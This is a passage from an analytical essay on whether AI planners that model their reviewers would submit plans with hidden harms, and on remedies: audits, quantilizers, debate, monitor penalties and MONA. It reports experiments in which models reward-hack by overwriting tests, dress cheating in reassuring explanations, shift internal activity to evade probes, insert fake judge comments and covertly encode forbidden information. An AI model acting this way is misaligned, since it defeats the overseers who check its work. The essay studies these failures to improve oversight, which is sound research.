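The claim needs to specify how large a harm must be to count. A plan that runs for fifty years will almost certainly do some small damage that no committee member noticed, such as flooding a footpath every few winters. If that counts, hidden harms are already the norm, no matter who draws up the plans. A reasonable minimum is a harm that would have made the plan fail at least one checklist item if the members had known about it.

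The claim is about approved plans, which are a tiny part of all possible plans. Even if, among the possible plans that would pass the checklist, those with a missed harm outnumbered the others by a million to one, the planner might never propose any of them.

The claim also leaves out how large the harms are. If 60% of approved plans each dried out five wells, the average would be three wells per plan. If instead one plan in a thousand had a dam that failed and destroyed 10,000 homes, the average would be ten homes per plan. The second case is more dangerous, even though hidden harms are rare in it.

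### Availability, discovery and choice

Three things have to happen before a planner's model of the committee leads it to submit a plan with a concealed harm:

- **Availability** ($a$): among the plans the planner could produce, the one most likely to win approval has a harm that the committee would miss.
- **Discovery** ($f$): the planner finds this plan and correctly predicts that it would do best.
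- **Choice** ($c$): the planner submits it.

If $f$ is the rate of discovery when such a plan is available, and $c$ the rate of choice once the planner has found it, the share of submitted plans that carry a harm for this reason is $a \times f \times c$. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates:

| Availability | Discovery | Choice | Share of submitted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 13.5% |
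| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

All three have to be high. Even with discovery and choice at 0.9, availability must exceed 0.62 before the share passes one half.

A planner can find this plan without knowing about the harm, and would then submit it even if it cared about the farms.

The product is the share of submitted plans that contain hidden harms, and the share among approved plans may be higher. If the committee approves all of the plans with hidden harms but only half of the others, 13.5% of submissions becomes 24% of approvals. At those approval rates, hidden harms would be the norm among approved plans once the product passed one third.

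Other plans can carry missed harms by accident, as they do under blind search. If a share $q$ of them do, and the committee approves everything, the total is

$$afc + (1-afc)\,q.$$

With $afc$ at 13.5%, the total would exceed one half only if $q$ exceeded 42%. Most of the harms would then be unrelated to the planner's model of the committee.

An average over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose half of the planner's tasks are easy to review, with availability at 0.1, and half are hard, with availability at 0.9. If discovery and choice are 0.9 for both, hidden harms affect 8% of the easy plans and 73% of the hard ones. The overall figure is about 40%, but if a committee reviewed only hard cases, such as large dams, most of the plans it approved would contain hidden harms.

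### A planner that says what its reviewers would believe

A committee could try to lower availability by questioning the planner. If the planner's model of the aquifer shows dry wells in year twelve, the committee could learn this by asking about that year, provided the planner answers honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine why training may fail to produce honest answers.

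One example is an AI system that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A search then picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences put a fake in the diamond's place or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally.

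The owners therefore add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal computation to answer questions. They can grade its answers only in situations they understand, so they train it on those situations and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the system's internal representation of events into human terms. For example, if the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The "human simulator" uses the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

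A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If asked about the wells in year twelve, a direct translator would answer that they are dry, while a human simulator would answer that they are fine, because that is what the members would conclude from the summary.

If people never make mistakes in marking, both reporters fit the training data perfectly, and Christiano and his co-authors say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Every mistake favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Suppose 48 of the committee's 2,400 past marks, or 2%, were wrong. A perfect direct translator would disagree with the committee on those 48 marks, while a perfect human simulator would agree with it on all 2,400.

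Some remedies reward reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state, since a human simulator doesn't need most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers then change with the state without describing it. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the internal state, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

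The argument shows how availability could stay high even when the planner has the information that would lower it, but not how often this would happen. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they counted a method as a failure if they could describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones, because the system has already worked out what is going on. The argument doesn't address choice, since the search in their example always takes the best-looking option.

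### The ratchet

Training a planner against misconduct can make the remaining misconduct harder to find. Suppose a planner sometimes hides flaws in its work, and its developers catch some of these cases and train against them. The planner may become more honest, or it may get better at predicting which flaws reviewers will notice. If the developers need its work too much to stop using it after an incident, they retrain it and carry on. Eventually they catch nothing, and they cannot tell whether the planner has stopped hiding flaws or now hides only those that reviewers miss.

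How much this ratchet increases hidden harms depends on what replaces the misconduct that developers catch. Suppose that 80% of the planner's plans are honest, 15% hide a harm that reviewers catch and 5% hide one that they miss. Reviewers reject what they catch, so 5 of every 85 approved plans hide a harm, or 5.9%. If training removes the plans that reviewers catch, that share stays the same. If training turns half of them into honest plans and half into plans with harms that reviewers miss, the share rises to 12.5%. Even if all of them became plans with missed harms, the share would reach only 20%.

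For hidden harms to become the norm, plans with missed harms must also score higher than honest ones. Suppose there are 5 such plans for every 80 honest ones, and each round of training multiplies that ratio by 1.1. Plans with missed harms would then become the majority in the thirtieth round. If honest plans scored slightly higher, the ratio would shrink instead. The ratchet raises discovery by teaching the planner what reviewers catch, but may leave the planner just as willing to conceal. It can't make hidden harms the norm where honest plans score best.

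Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant is a small example of the ratchet. After a filter screened out its false confirmations, it switched to a subtler trick.

One proposed remedy is based on the idea that a planner whose only goal is approval may be easy to satisfy. Suppose developers give it 95% of the full reward whenever they don't catch it undermining them, and the other 5% only for an approved plan. If an honest plan has a 0.7 chance of approval, the planner gets 98.5% of the full reward on average. A planner that conceals a harm gets the full reward if nobody notices and nothing if somebody does, so concealment yields more on average only when the chance of detection is below 1.5%. Under the earlier detection rule with no penalty, that threshold was 30%.

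The remedy has weaknesses. A planner that is sure of most of its reward may stop trying hard, and it may not believe that the developers will keep providing the reward. If it also has a larger aim, satisfying its desire for approval could give that aim more influence over its plans.

### Can reviewers keep up with long plans?

Long plans give reviewers more to miss. Suppose a plan contains 69 decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious harm that the committee would overlook. The chance of at least one such harm is just over 50%. If the committee approved these plans, hidden harms would be the norm even if the planner didn't model the committee at all. A planner with a good model of the committee could make this worse, or it could use that model to work out which of the 69 decisions the members need to hear about.

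In December 2022, Paul Christiano and a researcher from Conjecture, an AI alignment company, debated whether evaluators can keep up with AI planners. The researcher imagined human reviewers who, with help from AI assistants, can judge plans that reach up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within the day. Once it can plan years ahead, it proposes a plan whose damage comes much later, and the reviewers approve it.

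Christiano argued that however the planner had learned to plan years ahead without ever carrying out such plans, the assistants could learn in the same way. In the arrangement he described, the planner and the assistant are two outputs of one model and learn from the same episodes. The planner proposes plans, and people reward it according to the consequences they expect. The assistant answers questions about those consequences, and people reward it for answers that hold up under further questioning. If the planner learns something about groundwater, the assistant has access to it too.

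But the assistant may not pass on what it has access to. Christiano expected training to produce an assistant that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, unless some other way of answering fitted people's judgements even better. His report from the year before describes another way, the human simulator, which fits those judgements at least as well, and better wherever people make mistakes. He told the researcher that his work concentrated on this case, where the planner implicitly understands a consequence but the assistant doesn't use that understanding.

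The researcher also worried that planners would come to rely on outside tools, notes and successor systems, so that reviewers would see less and less of the reasoning behind a plan. Christiano thought that a planner building a successor would face the same problem as people building a planner, so the researcher still had to explain what makes that problem hard.

His case for evaluators that improve along with planners is mainly about availability. It requires evaluators to improve fast enough to offset better discovery, but not to become perfect. In the first row of the table, if a more capable planner raises discovery from 0.5 to 0.9 while better assistants halve availability to 0.15, the product goes from 13.5% to about 12%, so the two changes almost cancel out.

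### When the honest plan is the easiest to approve

The simplest reason to doubt that hidden harms would become the norm is that good plans usually look good. If the planner can produce a sound design that is sure to pass, drying out the wells gains it no extra approval. Exploiting an oversight also takes work, because the planner has to find it and still satisfy the committee on everything the committee does check. The corrected reading experiment, in which accuracy rose along with reward, is consistent with this.

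This reasoning is weaker when money is tight, because savings on anything the committee overlooks can pay for something it checks. Suppose the budget is 100 million and a sound design costs 110 million, of which 15 million protects the aquifer after year five. Without that protection, the design costs 95 million, and the planner can spend the remaining 5 million on a fish passage that satisfies another item on the committee's checklist. The plan most likely to be approved within the budget then contains a hidden harm. With a budget of 120 million, the planner could afford both the protection and the fish passage, and the sound design would score just as well.

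Availability is therefore likely to be high where reviewers demand more than an honest plan can deliver and low where honest plans pass easily, so a single figure for all planners and committees is hard to defend. The committee also has some control over availability, since it can raise the budget or drop requirements that no honest plan can meet.

### Do the numbers of bad plans matter?

Another argument for the claim is that far more plans look good than are good, so a search for plans that look good will nearly always end with a bad one. A similar argument appears in the dispute over "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue aims of their own later. As Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on scheming, describes it, a wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while good behaviour without scheming requires fairly specific goals, so there are in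 this sense more schemers for training to find.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on the other problems. Yet networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should not treat every possibility as equally likely, because training strongly favours some over others. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

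In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes objected that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count networks, because training adjusts a network and many different networks can compute the same function. Suppose that a network stores 8 million bits. A table that memorises the training problems might take up half of them, and the rest can be anything, which allows $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ networks. A short rule for addition might take up 1,000 bits, which allows $2^{7{,}999{,}000}$. Networks that have learned the rule therefore vastly outnumber those that have memorised answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn.

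Byrnes still thinks a counting argument supports the worry about schemers, since a simple goal that nobody intended takes fewer bits to specify than the intended one. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver must track both the truth and its story. But he thinks the extra computation matters little for a system capable enough to deceive.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two, using a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random line drawn across a circle from edge to edge is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. This has no definite answer until someone specifies what "random" means by saying how the line is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if a point is picked at random along a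 radius and the line is drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is picked at random within the circle.

The post's author accepts that counts are some evidence about AI systems, but thinks the evidence is weaker the less the counting resembles how developers train those systems. A commenter objected that goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny share under almost any way of counting. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but a selection process can still produce legs reliably.

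Counts of plans have the same weakness. Suppose that the water planner has ten designs and one of them dries out the wells, so 10% of the designs are harmful. If the harmful design could pass review with any of 100 different summaries, and each of the others with any of ten, then 53% of the passing pairs of design and summary include the harmful design. The planner doesn't draw at random from either list, so neither figure is the chance that it submits the harmful design.

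Counts do affect availability, but only together with scores. Suppose that $K_h$ available plans have a missed harm and $K_0$ don't, and that their scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for extreme values. If plans with a missed harm score $\delta$ units higher on average, measured on the distribution's own scale, the odds that one of them comes top are

$$\frac{K_h}{K_0}\,e^{\delta}.$$

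If 1 plan in 100 has a missed harm and $\delta$ is 3, the chance is 17%. It passes 50% only when $\delta$ exceeds 4.6. If 90% of the plans have a missed harm but those plans score three units lower, the chance is 31%. They could score lower if careless designs also tend to have flaws that the committee does see.

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) criticised counting arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. This is consistent with his warnings about grader-optimizers, because those warnings depend on what such a planner searches for and would hold even if overrated plans were rare.

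Belrose and Pope also give an example that makes hidden harms look more likely, though they use it to argue that scheming is unlikely. In it, a hospital's system has a language model write many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but would not start blackmailing administrators, however many plans it considered. This plan harms patients who need surgery, even though nothing in the system schemed. Scheming could therefore be as rare as Belrose and Pope believe while availability remained high.

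### What researchers have measured

Choice is the only one of the three that experiments have come close to measuring directly. The closest is Højmark and colleagues' honesty test, in which the late o3 checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the model was following a known preference and hiding nothing from the grader, so 0.9 would be a guess for a planner in actual use.

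The Go experiments and the simulated therapy conversations show that a system can find an evaluator's weak points with enough practice. They don't show how often a planner could find the best way to exploit a human committee that votes only once a month.

Nobody has measured availability for plans that people review. Researchers would have to find the most approvable plan for each of many tasks, then identify every serious consequence the reviewers missed. The rubric experiments come closest, but they compare whole sets of written answers and don't report how often the highest-scoring answer available was harmful. The published measurements are therefore compatible with a product of 13.5%, 73%, or close to zero.

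## Which forms of review take away the advantage of modelling the reviewer?

A committee can make the gaps in its review less useful to a planner without knowing what they are. It can check plans in ways the planner can't predict, select less strongly for high scores, or hear from an opponent that knows as much as the planner does. Developers can also change what they reward the planner for during training.

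### Random audits

Suppose an honest plan has a 0.7 chance of approval. Under the earlier payoff rule, concealing a harm then scores higher on average than honesty if the chance of detection, $d$, is below 0.15 at a penalty of 1, or below 0.05 at a penalty of 5. Suppose also that ordinary review never notices groundwater damage, but the committee has outside engineers study a random 10% of plans in full before the vote. If the engineers always find the damage, $d$ rises from zero to 0.10. That is enough to make concealment score lower than honesty at a penalty of 5, but not at a penalty of 1. In that case the committee would have to audit more than 15% of plans, or keep auditing 10% and raise the penalty above 2.

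If the committee draws the plans for audit at random after submission, the planner can't predict which ones the engineers will study, even with a perfect model of the committee's members. But the planner can also model the engineers. If the engineers use the same five-year simulation as the committee, $d$ stays at zero however many plans they audit. At a penalty of 5, the 10% audit works only if the engineers catch more than half of the harms in the blind spot.

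Even a perfect audit of 10% of plans would not deter the planner that values full reservoirs. With a penalty of 5, the planner could still expect 0.40 from concealing the harm, compared with 0.35 from honesty.

Audits don't deter blind search or a planner acting from habit, but they do show how often such planners submit plans with harms that review missed. Estimating that rate takes many audits. A committee that votes on one plan a month and audits one in ten would audit about twelve plans in ten years. If none of the twelve had such a harm, the true share of plans with one could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

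### Private tests

Keeping a test secret can help even an evaluator with blind spots. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of developers that train AI models to do well on benchmarks. It doesn't cover planners that submit plans for approval. The evaluator and the developer each know of only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the evaluator draws one test at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks the collection might contain, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

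Let $\mu$ be the distribution of tasks by social importance, $\tilde\pi$ the developer's belief about which tasks it may face, and $B$ the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. With one random test, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tasks. The loss is zero if the developer expects tests in proportion to their importance. A developer that knows what the evaluator overlooks has a very different $\tilde\pi$, and the guarantee is then weak.

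The secrecy also wears off. Suppose the developer starts with a correct view of what matters and sees $k$ tasks after each round. With $|F|$ tasks in total, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds is

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}.$$

With 1,000 tasks and ten revealed per round, this bound reaches $B$ after 34 rounds. The loss can never exceed $B$, so from then on the bound guarantees nothing. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier, because their variance is roughly proportional to $1/k$. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it had missed, which requires outside feedback.

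A water planner that doesn't know what the committee checks might likewise protect the aquifer as a precaution. But it would learn a good deal about those checks from ten years of minutes, and if the committee only asked new questions about familiar topics, the planner could still learn that nobody asks about groundwater.

### Selecting less strongly

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for systems that optimise only up to a point. Her system, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the plans that competent engineers would write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$ (the best tenth if $q = 0.1$), with probabilities proportional to those in the base distribution.

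Every plan in the top share becomes $1/q$ times likelier, and every other plan drops out. If $p(a)$ is the base probability of plan $a$ and $c(a) \ge 0$ is its harm, the expected harm is

$$\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.1$, expected harm rises at most tenfold. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the bound holds even if a perfect model of the committee ranks the plans.

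The water committee could approximate a quantilizer by collecting 200 blind drafts and picking one at random from the 20 that score highest. If 1 draft in 10,000 contains a harm that the review misses, the committee would pick such a draft at most 0.1% of the time. If it always took the top draft, that chance could be as high as 2%.

Choosing the best of ten sampled plans also makes no plan more than ten times likelier, but the winner outscores only 91% of the base distribution on average, compared with 95% for a random plan from the top tenth. *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the highest expected score for a given cap on how much likelier any plan can become.

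The bound is useful only if harmful drafts are rare in the base distribution. Suppose the 200 drafts come from an evaluator-aware planner and 1 in 5 conceals a harm. The bound is then ten times 20%, or 200%, so it guarantees nothing. On average, 40 of the drafts would be harmful, and they could fill all 20 top places. Even if the committee ignored the scores and picked a draft at random, it would choose a harmful one 20% of the time.

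A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has the same weakness. It covers an agent that divides its time among states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. If a share $s$ of those states have a true reward of zero, the guaranteed average true reward is $(1-s)\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the guarantee is 0.855 when $s$ is 5%, but only 0.18 when $s$ is 80%.

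*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further problems: where to get trusted distributions and how to choose an acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A language model trained on people's approval would be a poor source of base plans, because its ordinary drafts may already exploit those people's mistakes.

### Evaluators that learn alongside the planner

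A planner has time to learn a fixed evaluator's mistakes, so several projects in 2026 updated the evaluator along with the system it was grading. In Gao, Pal and colleagues' *DUET* (2026), one language model, the solver, carries out tasks such as editing spreadsheets, and another, the grader, scores the work. A third program leaves both models unchanged but revises the grader's instructions in one round and the solver's in the next. The solver and grader both improved on four benchmarks, and the solver did better than it did with two methods that keep the grader fixed. The revisions used no correct answers, although the researchers used labelled examples to decide when to stop and which version to keep. A variant without this step performed about as well.

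An evaluator that keeps changing can still change in the wrong direction. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a grader that writes new yes-or-no criteria for each set of responses. Part of its reward comes from separating the responses. A criterion met by a share $v$ of them earns $v(1-v)$, which is highest when half pass. But reversing every yes and no leaves this reward unchanged, even though the worst responses would then rank highest. A grader trained on this reward alone could also learn to separate responses by superficial differences, so the researchers also reward it for correctly ordering a separate set of responses already ranked by quality. Graders updated this way supervised better than outdated ones.

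Both projects measured overall quality, which can improve while a rare blind spot remains. The evaluator needs new information to correct a blind spot. The water committee could rewrite its checklist every month and still miss the wells if it only saw five years of data.

### Do penalties remove the behaviour or its visible signs?

Developers can also train a model against a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects misconduct. The danger, according to the ratchet argument, is that training replaces the misconduct developers catch with misconduct they miss. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this in settings where misconduct could be identified independently of the monitor. A small language model (4 billion parameters) solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that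 tested its program. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten training runs.

With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in cheating, and the penalty mostly changed the signs of it. The model increasingly surrounded its cheating with reassuring explanations when the monitor was a larger language model that read the programs. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% with this monitor. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the model first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe detected less.

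A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time but made random mistakes. These monitors performed as well as or better than real ones with similar or higher accuracy, because the model being trained couldn't learn a pattern in random mistakes. Real monitors tend to repeat the same mistakes, and different monitors often share them. After a model was trained against one language-model monitor, that monitor's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of three others not used in training had fallen by 30–34%.

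Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but encouraged more evasion. When probes flagged the responses, dropping those responses from training instead of penalising them stopped the shift in internal activity, but the model could still cheat in ways that the probe had never recognised. Dropping responses flagged by language-model monitors brought no benefit.

Easier problems also reduced cheating. When the model could initially solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating. This fits the payoff rule, under which misconduct becomes less attractive as honest work becomes more likely to succeed.

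Better-designed monitoring reduced the misconduct itself in two other settings. In medical conversations, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, combining a stronger language-model monitor, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without that reward. In short biographies, a similar combination stopped the model from inventing facts for extra credit, but probes helped only slightly. Both results come from one small model and involve behaviour that the researchers already knew how to recognise.

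### An opponent with the same knowledge

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. For the water plan, the opponent could be a copy of the planner that gains when the committee rejects the plan. If the planner's groundwater model predicts that wells will run dry in year twelve, the opponent has the same model and a reason to tell the committee. The chance of detection then depends on what the opponent can find and explain, so the planner gains less from a gap in the committee's own knowledge.

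The strongest recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and its reward, $r$, was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution, wrote a short objection and earned $1-r$. Training never used the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check the judge.

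Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and nearly all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy did not collapse.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
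| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. The gain at the peak is only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training.

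The critic had to learn along with the model, since in early trials an unchanging critic worked no better than no critic. It also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

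A critic that is rewarded for every rejection will also object to sound plans. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic learned to nitpick even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. If such objections lead to the rejection of honest plans, concealment becomes more attractive to the planner.

The critic must also know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, without training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is an exact copy of the planner knows everything the planner knows, including what the judge doesn't, but it can't reveal damage that the planner hasn't foreseen.

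In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. Their five experiments involved 507 people and questions about little-known technologies, each with one true and one false answer. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging, although guessing would have scored 50%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not improve accuracy. A committee that hears only from the planner is in roughly the same position. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges mostly gained much less than people did, and some got worse.

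### Arguments too long to refute

The opponent may know that a plan is harmful and still be unable to show why. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the planner supports its claim that the wells are safe with 200 statements about rock layers, rainfall and pumping. The opponent's own model shows that the wells will run dry, so it knows that at least one statement is false, but it can't tell which. If only one is false and the committee checks one at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the mistake. Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because a sound plan may also need 200 statements.

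*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One side breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to identify the false one. The method can't settle an argument, even a correct one, if the conclusion depends on tiny changes in these estimates. For example, if 200 independent statements each have a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 82%. At 99% each, it falls to 13%.

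*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents newer rules with worst-case guarantees. It also returns to a stricter standard from the earlier theory, under which a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what its opponent does. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters and judges. The DeepMind experiment doesn't show whether trained models would follow such strategies, because its critic wrote a single short objection to a mathematical solution.

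### Approval of one step at a time

Some ways of exploiting a reviewer take several steps. A planner might first choose a five-year simulation and then submit a design whose damage begins in year six. If the design wins approval, ordinary reinforcement learning also strengthens the earlier choice, even if nobody noticed the connection. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that doesn't pass the reward for approval back to earlier steps. The method, which David Lindner described on AXRP, is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

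Each step earns only its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the step to be later. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what actually follows. Suppose the first step of the water plan has no immediate reward of its own:

| First step | Overseer's approval of the step | Chance that the plan later passes | Reward credited to the step in ordinary training | Reward credited to the step under MONA |
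|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year simulation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Fifty-year simulation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the short simulation because it helps the plan pass, whereas MONA favours the long one even if the overseer has never realised how a short simulation could mislead the committee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for each step. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

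In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not notice. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this. Similarly, in a simple grid game, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, but MONA training did not.

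The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision and scored the summary by the outcome, and the summaries began to convey nationality again. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible rather than whether it worked.

MONA loses some good plans along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers expect MONA to get less measured reward than ordinary training and don't recommend it for current systems, which they consider too weak to justify that loss. MONA also removes only the reward for multi-step schemes, so a model could still attempt them because of something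 it learned elsewhere.

MONA also does not help with harm that fits within a single step. If the committee votes once on a finished plan, the whole plan is one step, and training still rewards a design that exploits the groundwater blind spot. For MONA to help, the overseers would have to judge decisions separately, such as the choice of aquifer or the length of the simulation, and each decision would have to be small enough for them to understand. Even then, someone would have to recognise, when the planner chose the aquifer, that the wells might run dry twelve years later.
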